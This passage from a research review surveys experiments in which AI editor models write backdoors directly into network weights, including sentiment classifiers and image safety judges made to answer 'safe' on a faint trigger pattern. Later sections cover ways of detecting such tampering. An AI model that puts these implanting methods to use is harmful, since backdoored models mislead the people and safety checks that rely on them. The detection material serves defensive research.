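On digits, all five backdoors worked every time and left accuracy at 95.0%. This was probably the easiest case because the corner of a digit image is almost always black. A photograph's corner can contain anything, including something white, so a backdoor there is more likely to interfere with normal images.

Only Astra succeeded on the language model. It changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary articles by only 0.3 points. The false positive rate, which is the share of articles on other topics that the model wrongly gave the attacker's label, rose from 0.70% to 0.95%. Fine-tuning on poisoned data also produced a backdoor that always worked, but it did slightly more harm, leaving accuracy at 94.0% and the false positive rate at 1.25%. Astra also succeeded on two other versions of the model, one of which had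 not been fine-tuned for the news task.

The number of weights changed was a poor predictor of the result. Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights in the language model, almost a hundred times as many as Astra, but did not create a backdoor. Of the four edits that worked on photographs, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights but did the most damage.

It isn't clear how Astra managed this without running the language model. Wang and colleagues looked for explanations in two editing cases, but these came from Sol and DeepSeek, which both failed this task in the main comparison. Sol's notes suggest that the trigger's position might help the model recognise it. Every test article had the trigger word at the end, so the results don't show whether Astra's backdoor would work if the word appeared elsewhere.

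The success rates also describe particular edited models. Astra's 100%, for example, comes from one edited model that responded to the trigger in all 1,710 test articles. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of the editing attempts, so they can't estimate how often a new request would succeed.

The task was also limited. The researchers took the most probable of four topic labels as the model's answer, so the model didn't have to write anything, and the edit only had to raise one score, as with the classifiers.

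### An editor that could test its own work

Liu and colleagues gave their editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, much more information. The same model had failed on Wang and colleagues' language model. This time it could run the target, measure the effects of its edits and use about 770 labelled reviews. It could not use gradient training, and nobody told it which layer to change or how.

The goal was to make a language model label positive reviews "negative" when a certain symbol, the trigger, appeared after the review. Negative reviews, and reviews with similar symbols, were supposed to keep their correct labels. Liu and colleagues ran 18 sessions on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, half with film reviews and half with reviews of businesses. They tested each edited model on thousands of other reviews. On average, the trigger worked on 99.2% of positive reviews of the type used for editing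 and 97.6% of the other type. Before the edits, it had worked on at most 5.1%.

The first attempts were much worse, changing only 67% to 90% of triggered positive reviews, depending on the model. They also caused the near-trigger leakage of 25 to 55 points described earlier. The final versions leaked about 4 points, though on a different set of reviews. The editor revised its work in 17 of the 18 sessions. In one, an early version fired on every positive review with the trigger but also mislabelled a third of the negative reviews in which the symbol was doubled. A later attempt pushed in the wrong direction and lost the backdoor. The editor corrected both problems after measuring them, and the final version worked every time.

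Selectivity depended on the reviews used for editing. The film reviews averaged 197 words and the business reviews 118.

| Reviews used for editing | Reviews used for testing | Attack success | Worst near-trigger leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Film | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| Film | Business | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| Business | Business | 99.8% | 3.6 |
| Business | Film | 97.0% | 9.9 |

Edits made with the short business reviews leaked almost three times as much on the longer film reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of text, which allows more leakage on inputs the editor never tested. The averages also include some poor results. One model edited with business reviews leaked 17 points on film reviews, and another's backdoor worked only 76% of the time on them.

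The edits were small in different ways. In 17 sessions, the editor made a rank-one or similar edit, which changed millions of weights slightly. One of these changed 22.5 million weights, but the change was only 0.54% of the length of the original weight table. In the other session, the editor rewrote a single unit with 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. That backdoor was one of the most selective in the study, working at least 99.8% of the time and raising errors on near misses by no more than 0.05 points. It was the only edit that resembled the single detecting unit in Tyukin and colleagues' theory.

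Almost all the final edits were in the model's last block of layers. The trigger and its near misses look much alike at the start of the model but are easier to tell apart by the end, because attention has combined each symbol with its surroundings. In the one session where the edit stayed in a middle block, the change was larger relative to the original weights, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 6.3 points. Across all 18 models, average accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice tests and fell by 0.9 points on school mathematics.

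These 18 sessions come closer than Wang and colleagues' results to showing how often a request succeeds, because every session ended with an edited model that passed a check on hidden reviews. But some sessions were reruns, and three replaced earlier sessions so that every edit would comply with the study's rules. All 18 used the same editor, trigger and prompt format, so the success rate for other requests could be quite different.

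The fixed prompt format may be an important limit. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares harmless edits by four editors across six tasks. The edits usually preserved the models' general language abilities but did not work when the prompt was worded differently. If the same is true of backdoors, Liu and colleagues' triggers might stop working when someone rewords the request for a review's sentiment.

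### How much feedback helps

The two studies used the same editor model but had opposite results on language models.

| | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could the editor run the target? | No | Yes |
| Labelled examples | None | About 770 |
| Size of target | 0.5 billion weights | 0.8 to 3 billion weights |
| Task | Four news topics | Positive or negative reviews |
| Edited models reported | 1 | 18 |
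| Attack success | 3.5% | 99.2% |
| Change in clean accuracy (points) | −19.3 | +0.3 |

Feedback is the obvious explanation. An editor that can run the model can find out how strongly the trigger registers inside it and which other inputs look similar, then correct mistakes it could not have predicted. But the targets, tasks and triggers also differed, and larger models may be easier to edit. Wang and colleagues report only one edited model for this pairing, so bad luck could also explain the result.

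Comparisons within a single study provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues' editor sharply reduced leakage between its first and last attempts at the same task. Takehi and colleagues had Astra write the weights of a network that plays Go on a small board, with and without test runs. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that the network won 26% to 43% of games against a conventionally trained network of the same size when Astra had no test runs, and 70% to 79% when Astra had 50.

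However, more test runs didn't always help. In the Qwen repair, Astra's edit raised the instruction-following score to 49.0% with 10 runs, 39.9% with 25, and 62.3% with 50. Takehi and colleagues tried each number of runs once, so some of this variation may be chance.

Feedback isn't always necessary. Astra succeeded on Wang and colleagues' language model without any. Maier also describes a network that had to drive a simulated car over a jump and failed in all 256 attempts. Astra rewrote 3.5% of the network's weights without tools or test runs, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. Feedback may therefore matter most when the editing model is weaker or the network it edits is harder to understand.

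When a language model chooses the edit, it is also harder to tell whether the edit came from understanding or from trial and error. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) examined the records of the Qwen repair. Astra took about 15 minutes to find the internal pattern linked to repetition, then about 8 hours to decide which weights to change and by how much. Barry replaced the second step with a standard optimisation method that takes a few minutes. His edit changed an eighth as many weights and, in his tests, scored about the same on MATH-500 (51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit).

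*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from search instead of understanding. The language model tested there could not run code or the target network. When it tried to work out what a network did, it relied mostly on small local calculations and prior expectations, and did not trace how the weights worked together.

This distinction matters for judging how well language models understand weights, but probably much less for judging the danger. Anyone who can edit a model's file can normally also run the model, so a real attacker would have little reason to accept Wang and colleagues' restrictions. Liu and colleagues' sessions took an average of 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 each. The same approach has harmless uses. *WeightLoop* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used new measurements to guide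 edits to four scientific prediction models and reduced their main errors by 5% to 19%.

### A weight edit and a faint image pattern designed together

Dabholkar and colleagues made small changes to both the inputs and the weights of five vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text or a judgement. Two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edited the weights and designed the trigger, a faint pattern over the image. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 4 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, the limit used in the ImageNet robustness tests described earlier.

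Three of the models judge whether an image is safe under a written policy, and the attack made them label it safe. The other two answer questions about text in images, and the attack made them answer with a chosen number. The table gives each model's range of success rates over three test sets.

| Model | Task | Weights changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Judging images | 0.003% | 93–98% |
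| QwenGuard | Judging images | 0.019% and 0.023% (two agents) | At least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Judging images | 0.015% and 0.0003% (two agents) | At least 98% |
| PaliGemma | Reading text | 0.014% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | Reading text | 0.003% | 78–100% |

Performance on images without the trigger changed by at most about two points. The backdoors in the first three models in the table also worked under safety policies that the agents had not used while editing, with success rates of at least 95%.

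A faint pattern can work because many small changes add up, as in an adversarial example. Here, though, the agent could also fit the weights to the pattern. Hong and colleagues had combined the two in some of their handmade backdoors, but only in classifiers.

Dabholkar and colleagues don't report trying the triggers on the original models. The omission hardly matters for the models that read text, because an unedited model would be unlikely to answer with the attacker's number. For the models that judge images, it leaves a little doubt about how much of the effect comes from the new weights.

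The trigger was less reliable on tall, narrow images. Qwen2-VL gave the attacker's exact answer on every receipt whose height was less than 1.5 times its width, but on only 55% of those two to three times as tall as wide. The failures were garbled versions of the attacker's answer, so the trigger still prevented a correct reply. A likely reason is that software resizes images before the model processes them, which can distort a faint pattern. The main tests compare only clean and triggered images, so they don't measure whether similar patterns also trigger the attacker's answer.

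The agents sometimes found different solutions. On ShieldGemma 2, Opus changed the last layer so that the trigger raised the score for a "safe" verdict. Mythos changed the part that processes the image, so that the rest of the model received something close to a blank grey picture, which it judged safe. Mythos's solution changed about a fiftieth as many weights as Opus's. For the two models that write out their verdict, the agents produced much the same design as Lazarus, though they had no internet access during the task.

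The agents relied heavily on feedback, although the paper's title describes the method as "one-shotting". They ran each image-judging model about 2,200 to 3,600 times, of which 64% to 90% were to check and refine the edits. On ShieldGemma 2, Opus's first complete edit also changed the model's answers to clean images. Opus traced the damage to particular changes, reversed them and edited other parts of the network instead. Each completed agent run cost less than $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight agent runs, in which Mythos was working on LlavaGuard.

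### A lack of precision

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that language models' ability to edit other networks is much more uneven than these successes might suggest. It tested five editors on up to 42 tasks, none of which involved backdoors. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine success at the task with penalties for damage to other abilities, large edits and heavy use of test runs. The table shows the two best editors.

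| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a small network from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The editors were good at understanding and writing small networks but much worse at repairing existing ones, especially language models. None of their repairs worked nearly as well as those fitted with gradients. Marasini and colleagues conclude that editors still lack the precision to fix a large language model without harming its other abilities. On four tasks that involved repetitive reasoning like Qwen's, only Opus and one other Claude model scored above zero, and GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt them.

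The true scores may be somewhat higher. Marasini and colleagues gave a zero to any run their software flagged for possible rule-breaking, and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. For half of the tasks, the reference solution used information or methods the editors didn't have, so there may be good solutions that an editor could not reasonably find. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful editor in Wang and colleagues' study, did not take part.

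The low repair scores don't necessarily conflict with the backdoor results. Someone repairing a model has to find what is wrong and change behaviour that may be entangled with everything else the model does. An attacker can choose a distinctive trigger, use units that matter little to the rest of the model and settle for a simple response. Backdoors are therefore easier in some respects, but the leakage in Liu and colleagues' first attempts shows that precision is still a problem.

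## Whether an edit creates a behaviour or calls up one the model already has

A successful weight edit can work by selection or by creation. In selection, the model learned the behaviour in training and the edit only brings it out, much as an adversarial example exploits features that a network already has. An edit works by creation if it adds a rule or a computation that the model did not have in any form. If small edits can only select, an attacker is limited to what the model can already do.

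A model that fails at a task may still have the ability to do it. One way to check is to give it help in the prompt, such as a description of the method, as Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) does in *Don't Train It, Write It*. If the model then succeeds, an edit with the same effect has probably called up an existing ability. A successful edit is much better evidence of a newly created ability when the model fails even with help.

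### The dispute over the loop repair

Before Astra's repair, Qwen3.5-0.8B finished only 7% of its competition mathematics answers within the length limit, so unfinished answers could account for nearly all of its errors. Goedecke (2026) argued in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the model had never lacked mathematical ability as such.

A control experiment by Takehi and colleagues suggests the same thing. They gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and Astra's edits barely improved the model's mathematics. They concluded that an edit can free a blocked ability but can't supply a missing one. One failed attempt doesn't prove that an edit can't supply a missing ability, especially when the model is a third of Qwen's size.

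The way the repair works also suggests that it selects a behaviour Qwen already has. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Barry explains that this list shifts in a consistent direction when Qwen is looping, and that Astra changed two layers so that their outputs point the opposite way. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations along a fixed direction. In Astra's version, the strength of the push depends linearly on the current activations, and the push itself contains no mathematics.

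### Small changes with broad effects

Even fewer weights can stop the loops. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy on the same mathematics test rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Fine-tuning 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%. The training examples were the model's own correct answers, so they contained only mathematics it could already produce.

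Most of the chosen weights multiply inputs that hardly vary. If one of a layer's inputs is always close to c, changing its weight by δ moves the output by about cδ, whatever the text. The edit therefore acts like a constant added at every token. Syed confirmed this by showing that adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

An edit that improves a model on one task can also improve it on others. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra edit the same Qwen model separately for each of several tests. The mathematics edit changed 1,023 weights and raised accuracy from 8.4% to 37.8%. The table compares that edited model's results on other tests with those of models edited specifically for them.

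| Test | Original | After the mathematics edit | After an edit made for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science problems (SciBench) | 1.4% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.4% | 33.6% | 58.1% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 25.3% | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mathematics edit did better on science problems than the edit made for science. The 1,023 changed values take up about two kilobytes, far too little to hold the scientific knowledge needed for a 20-point gain. The model must have had most of that knowledge already.

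Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found the same pattern well beyond loops. They trained adapters for 17 ordinary tasks on each of 18 language models using LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a structurally simple addition to each weight table. They then split what each adapter adds to the activations into an average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. The average alone kept 85% of the improvement and the remainder alone kept 61%, so their effects overlap a good deal.

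Gröger and colleagues also trained a "shift adapter", which is one constant vector per layer. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the adapter has about 40,000 numbers and LoRA has 9.2 million. Average accuracy was 74.6% with the shift adapter, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% with neither. They conclude that the models already had these abilities "in potentiality", a term they take from Aristotle, and that adaptation only puts them to use.

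A constant shift can still affect inputs differently. Suppose a unit outputs its total when the total is positive and zero otherwise, and that the total is −2 for input A and −0.5 for input B. Adding 1 to both totals leaves the output at zero for A but raises it to 0.5 for B. This difference comes from the original weights, which gave A and B different totals.

### Random changes that improve a model

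The most surprising evidence for selection comes from changes that nobody designed. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, typically about 0.001 per weight, and measured how often the model got better at a task. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P( s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m )

where s is the model's score, ε is the random change and m is the required improvement. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and the density rose steadily with size. Near the small models' weights, most random changes did harm. Near the large ones, many changes helped.

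Most of the helpful changes were specialised. In tests of 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, a change that improved performance on one task often reduced it on another. This specialisation increased with model size.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 and combines the altered models' answers by voting. In models with up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat standard methods with the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain, as with some of the standard methods, came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. For some tasks, the single best change gave decent results. Picking one change out of 5,000 supplies only about 12 bits of information about a task, so nearly all of the ability must come from the original model.

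A simpler experiment suggests why these changes exist. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves, then randomly changed their weights and tested them on continuing a straight line. The changes had almost no effect on an untrained network. They made a network trained on many kinds of curve produce many different continuations, some of which fitted the line well. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so no change could help. Helpful changes therefore seem to require varied training data. The image classifier that Sun and colleagues tested had learned only a single task, which may be why random changes of 0.001 per weight did almost nothing to it.

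Gröger and colleagues explain the random successes as changes that happen to activate an existing ability. This happens often only if the behaviour appears across a wide region of weight space, and solution density measures how wide that region is.

None of this shows that backdoors are common near a model's weights. Gan and Isola measured scores on useful tasks, which training had prepared the models for. A backdoor that links one chosen symbol to one wrong answer is a much more specific target. Dumford and Scheirer came closest to testing this with a random search on a face-recognition network, but the search failed for most pairs of faces.

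### Edits that copy the effect of a prompt

When language models edit other models, they often deliberately call up a behaviour the model already has. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* gave four editors 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding opposites or doubling a number. Before editing, the small model scored 0% to 3% on these tasks without examples and 89.3% on average with 16 examples in its prompt. In the runs that finished, the edited models averaged 88.5% to 93.0% without examples.

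In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to write a task vector into the weights. A task vector is the shift that examples in the prompt cause in the residual stream at the prompt's last token. The editor measured this shift, then changed the weights so that it happened without the examples. Nobody had told the editors about task vectors. Models fine-tuned on the same examples behaved similarly, giving the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items, compared with 83% to 85% for the edited models.

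The results differed when one editor received only the questions. For doubling a number and adding 7, it wrote circuits that worked digit by digit and got every new number right. For opposites, capitals and translation, which follow no simple rule, it stored the answers one at a time, and the model got at most 17% of new items right. Both kinds of edit put new content into the weights, so both create behaviour in a limited sense. However, each circuit took about ten million weights, roughly 2% of the model, and one left the model worse than random guessing at predicting ordinary text.

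In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where calling up behaviour the model already has stops working. Their editor, Claude Opus 5.5, made twelve attempts to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that also processes images, on six tasks. The largest improvement was in transcribing English documents. The character error rate fell from 0.67 to 0.36, mostly because the edit made the model start in the expected format. On English handwriting, the edit made the model add a space before punctuation marks, as the reference texts do, which cut word errors by about 40% but barely changed character errors.

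The model's problem with Arabic handwriting was reading the script. The editor calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's top-ranked token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One edit lowered the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the model more consistent in writing what it could already partly read. An edit with a larger budget raised the error rate to 0.90. Ordinary training on similar data teaches small models to read Arabic, so suitable weights exist, but these edits did not produce them.

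### Behaviours that were not there before

A network written from scratch has no earlier behaviour for an edit to call up. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) summarises how Astra wrote game-playing networks of about 20,000 weights, starting from zeros. They beat networks that a standard method had trained for 100 million steps. Compared with networks trained for 500 million steps, Astra's scored higher at Breakout (517 points to 25), but lower at Seaquest (53 to 89) and slightly lower at Asterix.

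Writing weights directly can give a network a behaviour that never came from training, at least if someone can work out how to compute it. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave Astra 126 problems in building small networks. It solved all 85 whose answer followed from the specification, but only 19 of the 41 that depended on real data it had not been given. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (2026), Toumbourou had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier, and the result resembled the handmade designs that researchers used before deep learning.

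Rivadeneira Quintero had an AI agent write exact multiplication of numbers with up to 20 digits into two existing language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but the finished models got essentially every longer problem right. Models trained using LoRA with the same budget got at most 2.1% of the longer problems right.

A second task required keeping track of objects as people swap them. The unedited Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 5 points above chance, even when its prompt included the method or it reasoned step by step. After the edits, all five versions scored at least 90% on every variant that the original could not do. Because help in the prompt had failed, this is clear evidence that the edits created the behaviour rather than calling up one the model already had.

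It is not evidence about small changes to existing weights, though, because in almost every session the agent left the original weights alone and added new parts. One multiplication module had 100 attention heads and 6,252 other units. At this model's width, those units alone have about 29 million weights, or nearly 2% of the model. For multiplication and object tracking, the agent also had a manual of designs that had worked in earlier sessions, but it worked out the circuit for two logic tasks itself.

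The added modules have the same basic structure as a backdoor. Each one responds to a particular kind of prompt and otherwise adds exactly zero. The models' predictions did not change on about a million tokens of unrelated text, but prompts that closely resemble the task can switch a module on.

### A new link to an old behaviour

Most published backdoors fall between creating a behaviour and calling up one the model already has. The edits link an existing behaviour to a trigger that training never paired with it. Liu and colleagues' trigger symbol, for example, had almost no effect before the edits.

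Gröger and colleagues trained adapters for ordinary tasks and for other behaviours, including a letter cipher and an arbitrary assignment of answers to words. Pretraining cannot have taught the model these two rules. The table shows how much of the improvement remained when they kept only the adapter's constant part.

| What the adapter taught | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| A general trait, such as answering in a certain language | 88% |
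| A familiar operation, such as returning the last word | 92% |
| An arbitrary cipher or table | 74% |

The constant part of the edit preserved the least of its effect when the rule was new, as we would expect if edits select behaviours the model already has. But a shift adapter trained directly on an arbitrary table did as well as LoRA. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the adapter supplies the table and the model supplies the ability to use one, since the table produces nothing on its own. A prompt containing a code book works in a similar way.

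In the simplest kind of backdoor, a symbol makes a model call a good film review "negative". The model can already distinguish the symbol from other text and answers "negative" to bad reviews. The edit only has to connect the two, and in one of Liu and colleagues' sessions, rewriting a single unit was enough. Saying that the edit merely calls up an existing behaviour is a poor explanation, because nothing in training tied that symbol to that answer.

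A false but plausible answer is less clearly a new link. An edit that makes a model name William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States strengthens a weak association, because the model already connects him with the presidency. An edit that produces the invented answer "Sakiko" has to link it to the question almost from nothing, though the model can already write the name. The flip counts in *TFL* fit this difference, with 4 flips for the plausible pair of answers and 32 for the unrelated pair. Links therefore seem to differ in how new they are.

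Adding a new link is not enough to give a model a multi-step skill it lacks. A trigger cannot call up 20-digit multiplication in a model that cannot multiply, and Rivadeneira Quintero's agent had to supply the calculation as well as the switch. The fixed commands that Zeng and colleagues planted in agents took about one edited unit per token and came out the same every time, so they are chains of links rather than multi-step skills.

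The new-link account explains the flipped label and largely explains the false answer, but it doesn't explain the missing skill. The trigger is limited in a similar way, because a small edit can make the model respond only to something it already represents internally. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, likewise treats the range of a model's existing features as a limit on what edits calculated without gradients can do. These limits matter less to an attacker as models improve. A sentiment classifier has only two answers to attach to a trigger, while a capable agent can already write programs and run commands.

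### What larger models should show

Larger models should be easier to edit whether edits call up existing behaviours or create new ones. A larger model has more abilities to call up, but it also has more spare units for a new circuit, and a circuit of a given size takes up a smaller share of the model. A high success rate in a large model therefore doesn't show whether the edits created the behaviour or called it up.

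The two explanations differ on what should make an edit hard. Under selection, difficulty depends on how close the model already is to the behaviour. The rising density that Gan and Isola found supports this, as do the results of Hu, Tang and colleagues for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. Astra kept the original weights in four of seven sessions, and the other three edits gained only 1.5 to 3.0 points. The model had little to gain on mathematics, where it already scored 97.7%. But it scored only 34.6% on a medical test and 1.5% on scientific programming, and editing barely helped with either. A larger model seems to have fewer obstacles to remove, and the edits did not supply the knowledge it lacked.

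If an edit creates a behaviour, the difficulty of implanting it should depend on the behaviour and not on what the model already knows. Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments on addition fit this prediction. Before editing, the model with 0.5 billion weights could almost never add numbers of 9 or more digits, and the model with 1.5 billion weights could almost never add numbers of 17 or more. After editing, all ten versions, five of each size, solved every test problem up to 30 digits. However, the experiments compare only two small models.

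Abilities created by an edit also do not spread to other tasks. Modules for six tasks raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score on a broad reasoning test from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a related model with 7 billion weights. But its scores on the test's other 18 tasks did not change. The loop repairs, by contrast, improved science and instruction-following as well as mathematics.

If a backdoor is mainly a new link, the amount of data or weight change needed to implant it should depend little on the size of the model. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments are consistent with this, since the same number of documents was enough at every model size. But they counted training documents, and the size of the weight change might still vary with model size. Zeng and colleagues' direct edits allow only a rough comparison, because although their backdoor was less reliable in Qwen than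 in the much smaller Nemotron, the two models come from different families and differ in much more than size.

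## Whether a changed model can be told from the original

Whether a weight change is imperceptible depends on what the observer has access to, because people don't look at weights as they look at photographs. Someone who has the original file can compare the two versions number by number. Someone who has only the changed weights can ask whether honest training would have produced such numbers. Someone who can only query the model has to judge by its answers.

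Training is partly random, so repeating the same procedure produces different weights each time. For a person who has only the changed weights, the closest counterpart of an "imperceptible" change is one that leaves the weights statistically similar to those from another run without tampering. If a test flags 90% of altered models and 5% of unaltered ones, its advantage is the difference, 0.85. A change is undetectable if no test has an advantage much above zero. Even a large change can meet this standard if the weights still look typical, while a small one can fail it by leaving a telltale pattern.

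### Comparing a file with the original

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's length. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, and flipping any one of them changes about half the bits of the hash. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so comparing hashes reveals even the smallest change to the weights.

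Converting a model's weights to another format or rounding them to fewer bits changes the hash, so a different hash doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The owner can repeat the conversion on the original and compare the results, if the conversion always gives the same output.

A hash is useful only if users can trust the published value, so a publisher can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A signed record can also name the base model, the training data and the software, so users can trace where a model came from. These checks would expose an altered copy, such as the version of GPT-J that Mithril Security uploaded in 2023, if users compared it with the original developer's release.

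But a signature shows only who vouched for a file. If the model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it, the signature will still be valid. The publisher may not know about the backdoor, because an outsider could have poisoned the training data.

A customer could ask for proof that the agreed training program ran on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this may not be enough, because some of their backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers that training starts from. The customer would have to supply those numbers, get proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several independent servers generate them together. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than training. The proofs also help only when the customer chooses the training method, and many customers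 hire a company partly for its expertise in choosing one.

Checking a file also can't detect changes made after the computer loads it. A bit flip in memory leaves the stored file intact, so its hash still matches. Hashing the weights in memory at intervals would reveal the flip, but only after the altered model had been running for a while. Error-correcting memory reduces this risk. Microsoft recommends protecting a model's integrity from development to deployment.

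### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Often there is no original that the model should match exactly. A fine-tuned model, for example, is supposed to differ from its base model, and someone who downloads it wants to know whether the difference includes a backdoor. A trusted copy of the base model helps a great deal in finding out.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each of the base model's tables of weights from the fine-tuned one. They then write the difference ΔW as a sum of rank-one edits, ordered by strength:

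ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each edit has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The strongest edits tend to correspond to what fine-tuning taught the model. The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two tables per layer and records how closely the model's activations align with them during ordinary use. It then flags any input for which the alignment falls outside the range recorded so far.

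The false alarm rate should fall as the model processes more inputs. If n inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is at most 2/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 monitored directions, so after 256,000 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one causes a false alarm is at most about 1%.

Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on at most 1.04% of ordinary conversations. It worked best on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which makes structurally simple changes, and less well on some models where training could change every weight. Without the base model, results ranged from perfect detection to little better than chance. The method also can't detect a trigger until someone uses it.

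Khilar tries to read the trigger from the weights before anyone uses it. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain token, the early tables that receive that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

s(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

where xₖ is the layer's usual input for that token, measured on the trusted base model. The suspect model never has to run, which matters if running it might be dangerous.

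The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning strengthens many of the same directions whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the average and spread of that token's scores across a few clean fine-tuned models. On three backdoors, this raised the number of recovered triggers from zero to three.

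With the rules fixed in advance, the method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two designs of language model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The owner can then easily defend the model by deleting the recovered token from every prompt. In a separate test on six backdoors, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy.

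These results are impressive, but they cover only one artificial task and models with at most half a billion weights. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, it ranked a backdoored model above a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

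### Examining the changed weights alone

Bullwinkel and colleagues scan for backdoors without a base model or any knowledge of the trigger. Their scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, which often contain pieces of these examples. It then picks out recurring phrases and tests whether any of them behaves like a trigger.

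A trigger tends to leave three signs: the rest of the prompt has low attention to the trigger's tokens, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one. The scanner can find a backdoor without the exact phrase because part of a trigger is often enough to activate it, so this near-trigger leakage makes detection easier.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

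Hughes, Xing and colleagues are less optimistic. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and found it easy to tell that something was odd about them. On a test of truthfulness, for example, the models' accuracy ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of cleanly fine-tuned models. But the trigger was hard to recover. Even when they knew what the attacker wanted the model to do, their best method recovered it only 42% of the time. A standard search method and their own variant of it never did, though both found other strings with the same effect.

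They also argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. An ordinary model switches to Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", which is a conditional behaviour much like a backdoor. Models have so many harmless rules of this kind that a search for any conditional behaviour would often raise false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using memorised poisoning data to find the planted rule. The argument is more convincing for backdoors that leave no such data.

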